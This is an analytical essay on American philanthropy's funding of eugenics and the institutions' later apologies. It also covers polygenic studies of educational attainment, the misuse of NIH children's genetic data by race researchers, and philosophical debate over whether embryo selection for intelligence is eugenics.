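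The Pioneer Fund began in 1937, with Laughlin as its first president. One of its first projects was to distribute *Erbkrank*, a Nazi propaganda film about the supposed success of eugenics in Germany. The fund's donors had far less excuse than Harriman, because by then American newspapers had reported on the German sterilisations and many geneticists had rejected eugenics. The fund later became important again in disputes over intelligence research.

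### Why it looked like good philanthropy

Davenport appealed to donors in a 1910 booklet with an argument that sounds modern. He complained that people had given tens of millions to relieve the weak and sick, but no important sum to learn how to prevent such weakness. He claimed that $10 million for eugenics would be "vastly more effective" than the same sum for charity, and that whoever gave it would be the world's wisest philanthropist. Philanthropy Daily, which quotes the booklet, connects this argument with the progressive ambition to attack the causes of problems instead of their symptoms.

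Davenport's cost-effectiveness argument had the usual appeal that one gift now could make many later gifts unnecessary. But his calculation would have been wrong even if his genetics had been sound, because it counted the people he wanted to stop from having children only as a cost to everyone else and left out what they would lose.

The donors also had eminent scientific advisers on the office's board, including Alexander Graham Bell, the pathologist William Welch and the economist Irving Fisher. *To the Rescue*, published in a medical journal in November 1915, welcomed the news that Harriman would put her fortune behind eugenics and declared that no humanitarian effort had "ever equalled this work of love". Ludmerer explains that belief in the power of heredity was then the dominant view of human nature, especially among educated people. Funding eugenics was therefore a very good way for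 a donor to be seen as both generous and scientific.

Some well-placed scientists dissented. The anthropologist Franz Boas called eugenics racism disguised as science. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan pointed out that nobody could claim a specific genetic cause for traits that social conditions clearly influenced, which undermined most of what the field workers were doing. A T. H. Morgan is also listed among the office's scientific directors. If this was the same man, Harriman and Carnegie could have asked a member of the office's own board for a second opinion.

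In the 1920s several biologists who had supported the movement, including Raymond Pearl and Hermann Muller, became critical of its leaders and stopped taking part. Others publicly denounced the movement in the late 1920s and 1930s. The scientific warnings were much weaker in 1910, when Harriman made her first gift, than when Rockefeller was paying for buildings in Germany. But people could object to compulsory surgery without knowing any genetics. Indiana was already sterilising people by law before the office existed, and Laughlin had made his 10 per cent proposal four years before Carnegie took over his salary.

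Rockefeller's philanthropy was habitually cautious, which might have kept it from funding eugenics. *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*, an article on the decline of homeopathy, suggests that the foundation gave homeopaths nothing partly because it avoided subjects that "smacked of controversy". But eugenics, unlike homeopathy, had many respectable supporters, and the foundation still funded it, presumably because the people it listened to did not consider it too controversial.

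### Why Carnegie withdrew

The Carnegie Institution did not properly test the Eugenics Record Office's work until 1935, when a review panel concluded that it lacked scientific merit. Davenport had retired the year before, and Laughlin's misuse of data had by then made him an embarrassment. According to Eugenics Archive, knowledge of what the Nazis were doing also made the end of the eugenics movement certain. Carnegie pushed Laughlin into retirement and closed the office on 31 December 1939, a few months after renaming it the Genetics Record Office.

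Carnegie kept the programme going for four years after experts had found it worthless. During that time, while still running Carnegie's eugenics office, Laughlin received an honorary degree from the University of Heidelberg for his contribution to German "race hygiene", as the DNA Learning Center's *Kaiser Wilhelm Institute and plaque, still image with detail* records, and became president of the Pioneer Fund. The endowment may have made closure harder, since the office's staff argued that Carnegie had accepted "a definite trust" along with Harriman's gift. The staff also complained that the office had been losing its unity and purpose ever since Carnegie merged it into a larger department in 1921, so there was some friction well before the review.

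Carnegie withdrew because it judged the science to be bad and an employee to be an embarrassment. There is little sign that concern for the people the states had sterilised played a part.

### The apologies

For decades Carnegie said very little about this publicly. Some seventy years after the closure, William Schambra, a critic of philanthropy at the conservative think tank Hudson Institute, asked Carnegie why he could find no apology. The institute's *Uncovering a Foundation's Central Role in a N.C. Medical School's Dark Chapter* quotes a spokesman's answer that eugenics had been mainstream science at the time. The spokesman also could not confirm that Carnegie had never apologised, because he did not know what its representatives had said since.

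Eric Isaacs, president of what is now the Carnegie Institution for Science, took a different line in his *Statement on Eugenics Research* of 12 August 2020 (Isaacs 2020). He said there was "no excuse, then or now" for having supported the work, which had made Carnegie complicit in decades of brutal acts by governments. He admitted that Carnegie had since tried to distance itself from its involvement. He apologised and promised to make the institution more diverse and to share the lessons of its history with scientists, but he did not offer anything to people who had been sterilised or to their families.

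The apology understates Carnegie's role in one respect. Isaacs wrote that Davenport "received Carnegie support", which makes him sound like an outside grantee. The Hudson Institute's *Carnegie's Midnight Confession* points out that he headed a Carnegie department and wrote chapters of the institution's annual reports. This matters for apportioning blame, because an employer can supervise and dismiss staff far more easily than a donor can control an independent laboratory. Carnegie Corporation of New York, a separate foundation that had helped fund the institution, supported Isaacs's statement and acknowledged that its own funding "regrettably included eugenics research".

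Other institutions followed in 2021. The American Museum of Natural History apologised in its *Museum Statement on Eugenics* (2021), a hundred years after it hosted the Second International Eugenics Congress. At an event on philanthropy and eugenics that autumn, Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, expressed deep regret for Ford's involvement and said that none of the great names of American philanthropy had escaped unscathed. Beasley (2021), in *Top global foundations mount effort to confront legacies of eugenics*, reported that the Rockefeller Foundation had begun an internal investigation.

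The Rockefeller Foundation gave a more limited response than Carnegie. Its president, Rajiv Shah, wrote that it was "currently reckoning" with its history, that it had to uncover the facts, and that its present work did not absolve it of past mistakes. He did not mention the German institutes or name any grant. Establishing the facts before apologising is reasonable, but historians had long known the main ones. Kühl had published the $325,000 figure 27 years earlier.

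Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory has responded mostly by making the history available. The office belonged to Carnegie, but the laboratory occupies the site and holds some of the papers. Anyone can check the donors' accounts or read the pedigrees, and the laboratory has digitised part of the collection. In 2022 it added a note to its archive guide that describes the office as rooted in racial and disability bias but does not apologise. According to RiverheadLocal's *The impacts of eugenics* (2024), the laboratory's website also has an essay headed "Good genes, bad science".

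The American Society of Human Genetics, a professional body rather than a funder, apologised on 24 January 2023 for its past involvement in eugenics. Some of its early leaders had supported forced sterilisation. According to Pérez Ortega (2023), in *Human geneticists apologize for past involvement in eugenics, scientific racism*, the society first spent a year examining its past and published a 27-page report. The report criticised the society's silence when others used genetics to justify discrimination against Black people. Smithsonian Magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism* adds that the society promised to promote diversity among its leaders and among participants in genetic studies, 78 per cent of whom are of European descent. Erik Peterson, a historian of science at the University of Alabama, called the report a great first step and hoped the society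 would press universities to teach this history.

### Did the association damage their other work?

There is good evidence that eugenics damaged the neighbouring science of human genetics. Ludmerer found that eugenicists had dominated the field from the start, so when their movement fell into disrepute in the late 1920s and 1930s, the field's reputation fell too and research suffered. An AI-risk funder might fear this kind of damage by association. Human genetics was making steady progress again in the 1940s, and after the war public alarm about radiation brought it much new attention.

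There is little evidence that funding eugenics damaged the foundations themselves. *What Research, to What End?* (Sachse 2009) describes how Rockefeller sent four representatives to Germany between 1946 and 1948 to see how it could help rebuild education and science there. They met many times with leaders of the Max Planck Society, the successor to the Kaiser Wilhelm Society. A foundation with a ruined reputation could not easily have done this. Carnegie also remained a major centre of astronomy and earth science for the rest of the century. Quieter losses, such as a scientist who declined a job or a community that distrusted a health programme, would be much harder for a historian to find.

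The more visible consequences came late and fell on the funders' successors. In 2021 two board members of Pathfinder International, a reproductive health charity, resigned. Both were descendants of its founder, Clarence Gamble. They disagreed with the charity over how to deal with his ties to eugenics, and also complained about staff turnover and a lack of transparency. The board of a charity working in poor countries was spending some of its time on the opinions of a donor who had died long before.

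### What a funder could take from this

A donor who worried only about publicity would have drawn the wrong lesson from the first thirty years. Harriman won praise for her gifts while doctors operated on people without their consent, and Carnegie's direct public apology came 81 years after it closed its eugenics office. Damage to funders' reputations was therefore a poor signal of harm, because it came far too late to prevent any. A funder in 1915 who asked what respectable people would think of the grant would have gone ahead.

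Anyone who funds genetic enhancement now can expect immediate criticism. That makes funders less likely to repeat this mistake, but public opinion still isn't a reliable test of whether a cause is harmful, because respectable people may admire the next harmful cause and may dislike some harmless ones.

A more useful test is whether a grantee wants power over people who have not consented. Laughlin clearly did, and Carnegie could have read his 1914 proposal before it accepted the office. Modern advocates of reprogenetics generally want parents to choose for themselves, which would pass the test at least for the parents, whether or not their methods count as eugenics. But a promise of consent may not last. In 1932 a committee of German doctors and the Prussian health council proposed a law for voluntary sterilisation, and a year later the Nazi government passed one that allowed force.

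Funders can also act on bad news sooner than Carnegie did. An independent review in 1920, before *Buck v. Bell* and before Germany copied Laughlin's law, might have found the flaws in the pedigrees that the panel found in 1935. Timing matters more when a grant helps to change the law, because the funder cannot repeal the law by ending the grant. American states went on sterilising people for decades after Carnegie closed its office in 1939.

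## Why is research on the genetics of intelligence and education so contested?

The Eugenics Record Office drew family trees, which could not separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Geneticists can now read the DNA of millions of people, which removes part of that difficulty. They have found that genes are linked to how long people stay in school and how well they do on mental tests. People who want to select or edit embryos for intelligence need such results. So do people who want to rank races by intelligence, some of whom have tried to do this with data from American children.

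### How an association study works

In a genome-wide association study, researchers examine millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter. At each place, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular letter. For each place, the researchers test whether people with more copies tend to have more of some trait, such as years of schooling, after allowing for sex, year of birth and broad differences in ancestry. *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology* describes a major advantage of this method, which is that researchers don't have to guess beforehand which genes matter.

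Testing ten million variants at the usual 5 per cent threshold would make half a million look important by chance, even if none of them did anything. Researchers therefore accept a variant only if the probability of getting its result by chance is below 5 in 100 million. Because the effects are tiny, studies need enormous samples to pass that test. *Genetic Variation Associated with Differential Educational Attainment in Adults* recounts that smaller studies had produced numerous false positives.

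To turn the results into a polygenic score, researchers give each variant a weight, *w*, based on the strength of its association with the trait. For a new person they multiply each weight by the number of copies that the person carries, *x*, and add everything up:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃ + …

Education became the most studied trait of this kind partly because it is easy to measure. Medical studies routinely ask people how long they went to school, but few give everyone an intelligence test. Rietveld and colleagues published the first large study in 2013. Others followed in 2016 and 2018, the latter by Lee and colleagues. The largest so far, *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families* (Okbay, Wu and colleagues, 2022), combined data on about 3 million people.

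| Study | People | Variants found | Variance in schooling explained by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rietveld and colleagues, 2013 | 126,559 | 4 | 2.6% |
| Okbay and colleagues, 2016 | 293,723 | 74 | 5.8% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | 1,131,881 | 1,271 | 10.1% |
| Okbay and colleagues, 2022 | 3,037,499 | 3,952 | 13.3% |

Okbay and colleagues used the same method to build all four scores, so the older figures differ slightly from those first published. Rietveld and colleagues, for instance, reported three variants and about 2 per cent.

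Each genetic variant in these results is linked to only a small difference in schooling, so none could be called a gene for education. One extra copy of a typical variant on the 2022 list is associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling, and even the stronger ones with less than a month. Adding participants also improves prediction less than it used to. The 2022 study had nearly three times as many participants as the one before it, but its score explained only about three percentage points more of the variation in schooling.

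### What the education score predicts

The score is informative about large groups. Okbay and colleagues sorted Americans of European ancestry into tenths by their scores. Among younger adults, 7.3 per cent of the lowest tenth had a college degree, compared with 70.7 per cent of the highest. Among people over 50 the figures were 6.8 and 53.0 per cent.

Okbay and colleagues write that the score cannot meaningfully predict an individual's schooling, and the arithmetic supports this. If a score explains 13.3 per cent of the variance, it reduces the typical error in guessing someone's schooling by only about 7 per cent, because the error depends on the square root of the variance that remains. Groups of hundreds of people can differ sharply in average schooling even when the individuals in them overlap a great deal.

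Genetic scores for education also predict more than years of schooling. Selzam, Krapohl and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting educational achievement from DNA*, tested an earlier score on 5,825 people in the United Kingdom. The score explained up to 9 per cent of the differences in their school achievement at 16, more than twice the share it then explained for years of education. The 2022 score explains 8.7 per cent of the variance in one verbal test and 6.1 per cent in an older test of mental ability. It predicts intelligence less well than schooling, which is unsurprising, since people also stay in school because they are diligent or because their parents can pay.

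### Brothers, sisters and strangers

Comparing siblings is the best way to check what a polygenic score measures. Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so two sisters raised in the same home may have different scores. If the sister with the higher score also gets more schooling, the family's income cannot be the reason.

Okbay and colleagues made such comparisons with about 53,000 people who had siblings in the data and 3,500 whose parents had both supplied DNA. When they accounted for the parents' scores, the effect of a person's own score on schooling fell to 0.556 of its previous size. The variance explained depends on the square of the effect, so only about 31 per cent of the score's predictive power came directly from the person's own genes. That share of the 13.3 per cent in the table is roughly 4 per cent.

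Most of the rest probably comes from the family and its surroundings. A mother with a high score has more education on average, and may earn more and live near a better school. She passes on both her genetic variants and her circumstances, and a study of unrelated people counts their effects together.

Scores built for cognitive performance held up much better in the same analysis, keeping 0.824 of their effect. But *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* reports that prediction of IQ was 48 per cent weaker within families than between them, about the same drop as for British school exam grades. The two analyses used different scores and different people. Their disagreement is large enough to matter to parents paying for a prediction, because a couple's embryos are all siblings and only the part of the prediction that holds within families helps them choose among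 the embryos.

Prediction falls even further when researchers apply the score to people of other ancestries. Okbay and colleagues identified their variants using only people of European genetic ancestry. In two American samples of people with African genetic ancestry, the score explained 1.3 and 2.3 per cent of the variance in schooling, or 11 and 15 per cent of the share it explained among people of European ancestry. Part of this drop occurs because the measured variants are often only markers for nearby variants that affect schooling, and the correlation between the two differs between populations. Differences in environment also contribute.

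One remedy is to study other populations directly. *Shared genetic architectures of educational attainment in East Asian and European populations* covers about 176,000 people in Taiwan and Korea, and again finds very many genetic variants with small effects. The European sample is still 17 times larger, so embryo scores sold today would work less well for most of the world's parents.

### Two claims that people run together

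A lot of the anger comes from confusing the claim that genes explain part of the difference between individuals with the claim that they explain average differences in test scores between races. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Even if genes accounted for every difference in exam marks among the pupils within each of two schools, one school might still have a lower average because it had no maths teacher.

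Peter Visscher, a geneticist at the University of Queensland, calls the evidence for the first claim overwhelming. Visscher (2022), in *Genetics of cognitive performance, education and learning*, recommends a summary of it by the psychologist Kathryn Paige Harden, *The Genetic Lottery: Why DNA Matters for Social Equality*. He explains that the title refers to two things nobody controls, which parents a person gets and which variants those parents pass on. Visscher co-wrote the 2022 study, so his praise comes from inside the field. Harden's subtitle shows that people can accept the first claim and treat it as a reason to care about equality.

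How much genes matter, and by what route, is still a legitimate scientific question. In the 1970s, three groups of researchers tried to explain the same correlations between relatives' test scores and reached very different conclusions. A later analysis showed that they had mostly started from different assumptions, such as how couples pair up and whether twins share an unusual environment. Researchers could not test these assumptions well without DNA data.

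If couples matched only on how long they had studied, the correlation between partners' genetic scores for education should be about 0.03. Okbay and colleagues found a correlation of 0.175. Partners evidently resemble each other in other ways that are associated with the score, perhaps including where they were living when they met. The finding counts against any simple model in which genes and upbringing act separately, and it makes it harder to treat a high score as a measure of purely inborn talent.

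### How race researchers got children's data

The second claim has a small group of persistent advocates, and their methods have harmed the whole field. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) describes how these advocates obtained data from two projects held by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). One was a study of about 9,500 children in Philadelphia. The other was the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, which has followed more than 11,000 children with brain scans, tests and DNA samples.

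Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, applied for the Philadelphia data in April 2018, saying he wanted to compare brain size and ability in men and women. According to emails released in a later lawsuit, a graduate student, John Fuerst, had told him that focusing on sex differences would be "a sneaky way" to get data for comparing races. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish blogger, had suggested that they could get away with a lot if they disguised their studies in medical language. Pesta denies that he misled the NIH, and says he wanted to improve Black people's lives by finding the cause of gaps in IQ.

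In August 2019 the group published a paper on race and intelligence in a journal that Pesta edited. They reported that among people of mixed race, those with more European ancestry scored higher, and concluded that genes were probably the reason. But ancestry in the United States also correlates with wealth, neighbourhood and how people are treated, and the group's only information on the children's homes was the parents' level of education. Pesta tried to estimate the children's skin colour by uploading their genetic data to a foreign laboratory, without the NIH's permission. Alexander Gusev, a geneticist at Harvard, called this approach "playacting at doing science".

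The NIH ordered Pesta to stop work on the Philadelphia data a month after the paper appeared. About a year later, while its investigation was still open, it approved his request for the ABCD data. In 2021 it suspended his access to all its repositories for three years, the most severe penalty it had ever imposed, and Cleveland State fired him the following year. By then he could not say for certain whether Fuerst had copied the data from the computer in his home.

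According to McIntire, the group has produced at least 16 papers from the children's data. One ranked ethnic groups by IQ, although most of the groups were far too small to support any conclusion. Social media posts based on the work have had millions of views, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok have cited some of it. Some of the funding came from the Pioneer Fund, whose first president was Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office. The fund gave tens of thousands of dollars to a foundation that Pesta and Fuerst set up.

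In their reply, *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, the scientists who run the ABCD Study condemned the misuse but complained that the newspaper had credited Pesta with 16 articles based on their data when he had published none. McIntire attributes the papers to the wider group and says that Pesta lost access before he had published anything from ABCD, so the two accounts disagree less than the reply suggests. The scientists also said that no confidential information had leaked, because the data carried no names or birth dates. This is a narrow defence, since they accept that Pesta passed the data to someone who had no right to it.

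They had kept quiet at first to avoid drawing attention to false claims that could hurt the children. Several families told McIntire they would never have taken part if they had known about such uses. The study's organizers say they are now talking to the families, but many participants are already adults and learned of the episode from a reporter.

### Who may use the data

The NIH releases data to tenure-track professors and senior scientists whose institutions vouch for them, and asks them to describe the research they plan to do. It also discourages "stigmatizing research" that could promote negative stereotypes. British authorities have been stricter with Kirkegaard and his European colleagues, barring them from the country's store of genetic data because they were "not bona fide researchers", as The Guardian reported in 2024.

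The NIH has approved more than 92,000 requests since 2007, and McIntire counted at least 63 cases in which the agency released genomic data improperly, a researcher used the data for an unapproved purpose, or the data were open to theft. That is fewer than one case per thousand approvals. The real number could be much higher, because the Government Accountability Office, a federal watchdog, found that the NIH lacked the resources to monitor all downloads and might be missing unreported violations.

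Since then the NIH has added compulsory training and a knowledge test. These may prevent careless mistakes, but they would hardly have stopped Pesta's circle, whose members already knew the rules well enough to plan around them. More fundamentally, judging applications by their stated topic can reward lying, because a researcher who wants to study race and intelligence will probably be refused if they say so but may get the data if they describe a different project. The rule is still worth having because it gives the NIH grounds to punish applicants who lie.

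Others think the restrictions already go too far. In 2024 Adam Candeub, now the top lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission, compared the NIH's discouragement of stigmatising research to the persecution of Galileo. The National Association of Scholars, an American advocacy group, responded to McIntire's story by complaining of an activist outcry to censor such data. But this research, unlike Galileo's, depends on other people's medical data. The ABCD families gave their children's DNA on certain terms, and a scientist's freedom to ask a question does not include a right to break those terms.

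### Explaining the results, and agreeing on limits

The Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, the network behind the education studies, publishes answers to frequently asked questions with its papers to prevent misreadings. The set for the 2022 study explains in plain language how people should and should not interpret the results. Anyone who downloads the consortium's data must also accept terms meant to encourage responsible use. These measures help a journalist, or a teacher who wants to know whether to test pupils' DNA, but do little to stop someone determined to misuse the findings.

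A more ambitious attempt came from the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute. Its 2023 consensus report, *The Ethical Implications of Social and Behavioral Genomics*, had 19 authors, at least five of whom had also worked on the 2022 education study. They agreed that research comparing individuals within a group on a sensitive trait requires special care in conduct and communication, and that research comparing racial or ethnic groups on such traits requires much more. They said these group comparisons should not be conducted, funded or published without a compelling justification. All the authors required at least a convincing argument that the study's design could yield valid results. *Wrestling with Social and Behavioral Genomics* (2023) adds that some also wanted the social benefits to outweigh the risks. Pesta's 2019 paper would not have met either standard.

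The authors also agreed that people should generally not use this research to deny anyone opportunities or benefits. But they could not agree on whether any practical use of social and behavioural scores, in schools, workplaces or reproductive medicine, would ever be ethical. Embryo selection for intelligence raises the same question. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine later advised clinics to hold off for now, which leaves the question open.

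### How much do scholars censor themselves?

Some scientists avoid the subject or avoid saying what they think about it. The best figures come from *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first interviewed 41 scholars to find out which conclusions were taboo. The answers overwhelmingly concerned genetic, evolutionary or other biological explanations for differences between groups, especially between Black and white people or men and women. The researchers then invited 4,603 professors at 133 American universities to answer an anonymous survey about ten such conclusions, and 470 replied.

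The professors were asked about ten conclusions, one of which was that genetic differences explain at least 10 per cent of the variance in race differences in intelligence test scores. On average, they rated it 29 on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). Their reluctance to share their views on it at a professional event averaged 40 out of 100, with a very wide spread, and they were more reluctant to share their views on five of the other topics. They were more willing to discourage research on this conclusion than on any of the other nine, but their average willingness was only 23.

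People who thought a conclusion was true were generally more reluctant to share their view than people who thought it was false. This could make psychologists appear to agree more than they do, though it doesn't show which side is right.

The professors most feared social consequences, particularly attacks on social media (64 out of 100) and ostracism by colleagues (55). They worried least about being fired (18), and tenured professors worried about it as much as untenured ones. Harm to their students and colleagues through guilt by association scored 41. A funder that is afraid of damaging its other grantees has a similar worry.

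Most respondents nevertheless thought badly of colleagues who petition to have papers retracted on moral grounds. But a minority can still make life unpleasant for researchers. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites surveys in which 9 to 25 per cent of academics in the United States, Britain and Canada, and 43 per cent of doctoral students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings.

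These numbers give only limited support to the idea that fear is holding back the genetics of intelligence. Only one in ten of the professors replied, and those who felt strongly may have been more willing to reply, or more afraid to. They were psychologists, few of whom would ever run a genome-wide study. Most importantly, the question was about race, and a scientist who would never discuss racial gaps at a conference might be happy to present a polygenic score for reading ability. The 2022 education study has more than 250 authors, which is hard to reconcile with a general taboo on the subject.

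### Should careful people stay in the field?

Critics can point out that misuse keeps recurring while the benefits are modest. The Hastings report lists stigma and discrimination among the risks, as well as the danger that talk of genes will distract people from improving schools. The benefits it lists are mainly improvements to research, with only indirect improvements expected in policy. For example, a team testing a tutoring scheme could use pupils' genetic scores to account for some of the differences between them. If the score explained 13 per cent of the variance, the team would need about 13 per cent fewer pupils. That would help, but last year's exam results would probably reduce the number further at no extra cost.

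The strongest defence of this research is its scientific findings. Geneticists who took the subject seriously found that two-thirds of the education score's predictive power does not come directly from a person's own genes, and that the score barely works in people of African ancestry. These findings are the best available answers to anyone who cites a polygenic score as proof of racial superiority. If everyone with a reputation to lose had avoided the subject, people like Kirkegaard would still be publishing, and fewer people could explain exactly where they go wrong.

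Avoiding the topic would not have kept data from them either. The NIH projects collected children's DNA to study brain development and health, and researchers would have done that even if nobody had run an association study of schooling. ABCD alone has led to more than 1,800 peer-reviewed articles. The critics have a stronger case for tighter control of the data than for scientists dropping the topic.

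The defence is uncomfortably circular, though, if the field's main benefit is correcting misreadings of its own results. This objection fails partly because race researchers were making their claims long before polygenic scores existed. The field also has some medical uses. The education score improves predictions for ten common diseases, on average by about half as much as a score built for the disease itself.

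### Who has paid

Pesta lost his job and his access to data after a finding of misconduct in the handling of data, so his case is poor evidence that a university will fire somebody merely for studying intelligence. His collaborators had much less to lose, since a blogger has no university job or NIH data access. Because such penalties mostly affect people inside institutions, they give respectable scientists a good reason to be careful and outsiders almost none.

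The deception harmed the institutions that had failed to catch it. ABCD's leaders had to defend themselves in public and win back the trust of families, many of them Black or Hispanic, whose children were the targets of the papers. Geneticists who never worked with Pesta may find future volunteers more suspicious.

Funders of the mainstream research have had an easier time. One of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is central to AI safety and supported the education consortium for about eight years. In April 2016 it recommended two grants worth $1,738,500 to the consortium and a related research centre. Good Ventures continued the funding with $2.25 million in January 2019 and lists the same amount again for September 2020. Open Philanthropy also gave some support to the Hastings project, according to The Hastings Center.

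Alexander Berger, who now runs Coefficient Giving, investigated the 2019 grant himself. Open Philanthropy's *University of Southern California* says the funder made the grant because the consortium had received much less money than comparable groups, did high-quality and replicable work, and was a model of careful public communication. So the largest AI-safety grantmaker was willing to publicly fund research on the genetics of education when it trusted the researchers. But the grant paid for basic science under a separate programme, and a grant to help parents choose cleverer embryos would be much more provocative.

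The support ended with two "exit grants". The first, for $1.5 million, is dated January 2024 in Good Ventures' grant description, *University of California, Los Angeles*. Open Philanthropy recommended the second, $1 million for New York University. These brought the total to about $8.7 million. Neither description gives a reason for the exit. Good Ventures announced in the same year that it was withdrawing from several unnamed sub-causes. It may have dropped genetics for the same reasons, or decided that the consortium no longer needed its support.

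The grantmaker budgeted for controversy while it was involved, intending about a fifth of the 2019 grant, some $450,000, for work on bioethics and public discussion.

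## Is modern genetic enhancement eugenics?

A funder who avoids genetic enhancement because they believe it is eugenics has an ethical reason, not just a reputational one. But people use "eugenics" to mean several different things.

Suppose a couple with ten IVF embryos pays a company to score the embryos for intelligence and implants the one with the highest score. Nobody has pressed them to do this, and they simply want their child to do well.

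| What makes something eugenics | Are the couple practising it? |
|---|---|
| Aim: having a child with better genes | Yes |
| Aim: improving the heredity of a population | No, unless that is why they chose |
| Means: deciding who may have children by their supposed genetic quality | No |
| Coercion: forcing people's reproductive choices | No, though the child has no say |
| Who decides: the state, or a group with one idea of good traits for everyone | No |
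| Who decides: anyone who chooses traits for somebody else | Yes |

The widest definition follows the literal meaning of the word, "good birth", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eugenics* (2014) calls a suitable goal for all prospective parents. On that definition, a woman who picks a healthy sperm donor is also practising eugenics, so the label would not be much of a criticism of the couple. Francis Galton, who founded the movement, had the larger aim of improving "human stock". The essay *What is eugenics?* (2026) defines eugenics by its means, as an ideology that makes people's reproductive rights depend on their perceived genetic quality. The couple's choice does not take reproductive rights away from anyone.

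Eugenics can be wrong without coercion, although many people would say that coercion is what made the old eugenics wrong. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) gives the good counterexample of a government paying light-skinned people to have children. This policy would force nobody and prevent no births, yet it would plainly belong with the old programmes. A social movement that pressured poor people not to have children would also be wrong, even if the state had no part in it.

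Benson-Tilsen thinks most eugenicists shared a line of reasoning that he calls the Eugenical Maxim. The reasoning is that some traits are good for a child to be born with and others are bad, that these traits matter enormously in total because there will be so many children, and that "we" should therefore use whatever tools we have to give children the good ones. He agrees that some traits are good, including high intelligence, but denies that this entitles any group to decide for everyone. He compares it to speech, since a person can think some statements are better than others without wanting a ministry to enforce that judgment.

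By his standard, the couple are not eugenicists as long as the choice is really theirs. He warns that if a clinic offers only one packaged score, whoever designed it has partly chosen for the parents. Some critics also call parents eugenicists if they impose their own idea of good traits on a child. He prefers the narrower definition because it separates the historical abuses from the uses he hopes will be humane, a slightly convenient reason given that he wants those uses to go ahead.

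The couple are therefore eugenicists under the broadest definitions, but not under those based on what went wrong in the twentieth century. We can't tell from the label whether they are doing anything wrong, so it is more useful to ask which of the old wrongs could return through choices like theirs.

### The liberal defence

Nicholas Agar (1998), a philosopher at Victoria University of Wellington, kept the word "eugenics" and tried to make it respectable. The old eugenics aimed to produce citizens who fitted a single model. In his "liberal eugenics", the state stays neutral and parents use genetic information according to their own values. A reviewer of his later book on the subject observed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that he was defending reproductive freedom more than enhancement itself.

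Defenders of genetic enhancement argue that parents already shape their children through schooling and diet, and that it is hard to see why doing so through genes should be different in principle. They add that the line between curing and enhancing is unclear, because "normal" human abilities already owe a lot to modern food and medicine. Sparrow (2010) sets out these arguments in *Liberalism and Eugenics* before attacking them, and explains a limit that Agar adds, which is that parents should make only those changes that would benefit a child whatever life he or she grew up to want. A height of 7 feet 2 inches is a great advantage to a basketball player and a disaster for a jockey, and parents cannot know which the child will want to be.

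Intelligence seems to pass this test, because it helps in most kinds of life. But Agar questions whether an IQ of about 160 is obviously better for a child, who might have an easier social life with a more moderate IQ. tsvibt's target works out to an IQ of about 205. Agar's rule might therefore allow the small gains that companies sell now but count against the much larger ones that the most ambitious AI-risk donors would fund.

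Julian Savulescu went further in 2001 with a principle he called procreative beneficence. He argued that parents choosing among embryos should pick the one with the best chance of the best life, considering traits such as intelligence as well as diseases. He sees this as a duty to make the world better. Parents don't owe it to the child, because a different embryo would have become a different person. Savulescu doesn't want the law to enforce the duty, but he thinks the state might have good reason to persuade parents, as it persuades people not to smoke. The philosopher John Harris likewise calls it a moral duty to use genetic technology to make people more intelligent.

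So Agar would probably permit what the couple did, and Savulescu would say they ought to do it unless some other moral reason outweighed it. Benson-Tilsen is closer to Agar, but he objects that liberal eugenicists still tend to look for one standard that fits every child. His alternative, genomic emancipation, leaves the decision to parents, with few exceptions. Under it, a government could, for example, give every couple a voucher for a clinic, but not one for having a child without autism. He avoids the word "enhancement" because it suggests that everyone already agrees on what is better.

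### Private choices and public results

In *Backdoor to Eugenics* (1990), the sociologist Troy Duster argued that eugenics could return without an official ordering it. Parents who are free to choose may still make similar choices, some because they share an idea of a desirable child and others because they fear their own child will fall behind. If enough parents make the same choices, the population changes much as it would under a state programme.

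Among defenders of enhancement, the bioethicist Ronald Green expects fashions in children to correct themselves. Allen Buchanan and colleagues point out that an advantage that depends on being ahead of others disappears once everybody has it, so parents may lose interest. Intelligence is only partly an advantage of that kind. It can help someone win one of a fixed number of places at a selective university, but it can also help them find a cancer treatment that benefits other people. A race among parents for clever children would therefore be less wasteful than a race for tall ones, though it would put much the same pressure on couples who would prefer not to join in.

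Benson-Tilsen asks parents not to make their sons 6 feet 8 inches tall, since everyone would be worse off if all parents did. A reader replied that Benson-Tilsen's own principles ruled out using the state, genetic counsellors or most social pressure to prevent this, which left only moral exhortation. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a significant problem and said he was not satisfied with his own answers. His best guess was that clinics should adopt strong professional rules against it, and he conceded that there might have to be some kind of ban.

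Sparrow thinks all liberal eugenicists face this dilemma. If they let parents act on their own assumptions, existing prejudices will shape the next generation, and Sparrow warns that the result could be a society that is overwhelmingly white, blond, blue-eyed and heterosexual. Sex, skin colour, looks and sexual orientation are particularly awkward for Agar because they do not fit neatly into his distinction between abilities and ways of life. If liberal eugenicists instead ask the state to protect children from choices shaped by prejudice, state decisions become central to the new eugenics, as they were to the old.

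The second half of this dilemma seems overstated. Governments already overrule parents who refuse life-saving treatment for a child, without deciding what kind of adult the child should become. A ban on selecting for skin colour would take one choice away from parents without giving officials the power to make it. The first half is harder to answer. Agar would forbid parents to engineer lighter skin because it would reinforce racism, but no such rule would deal with all the pressures Duster describes. Selection for intelligence would be biased even if no parent were prejudiced, because the existing scores predict much less well for people without European ancestry.

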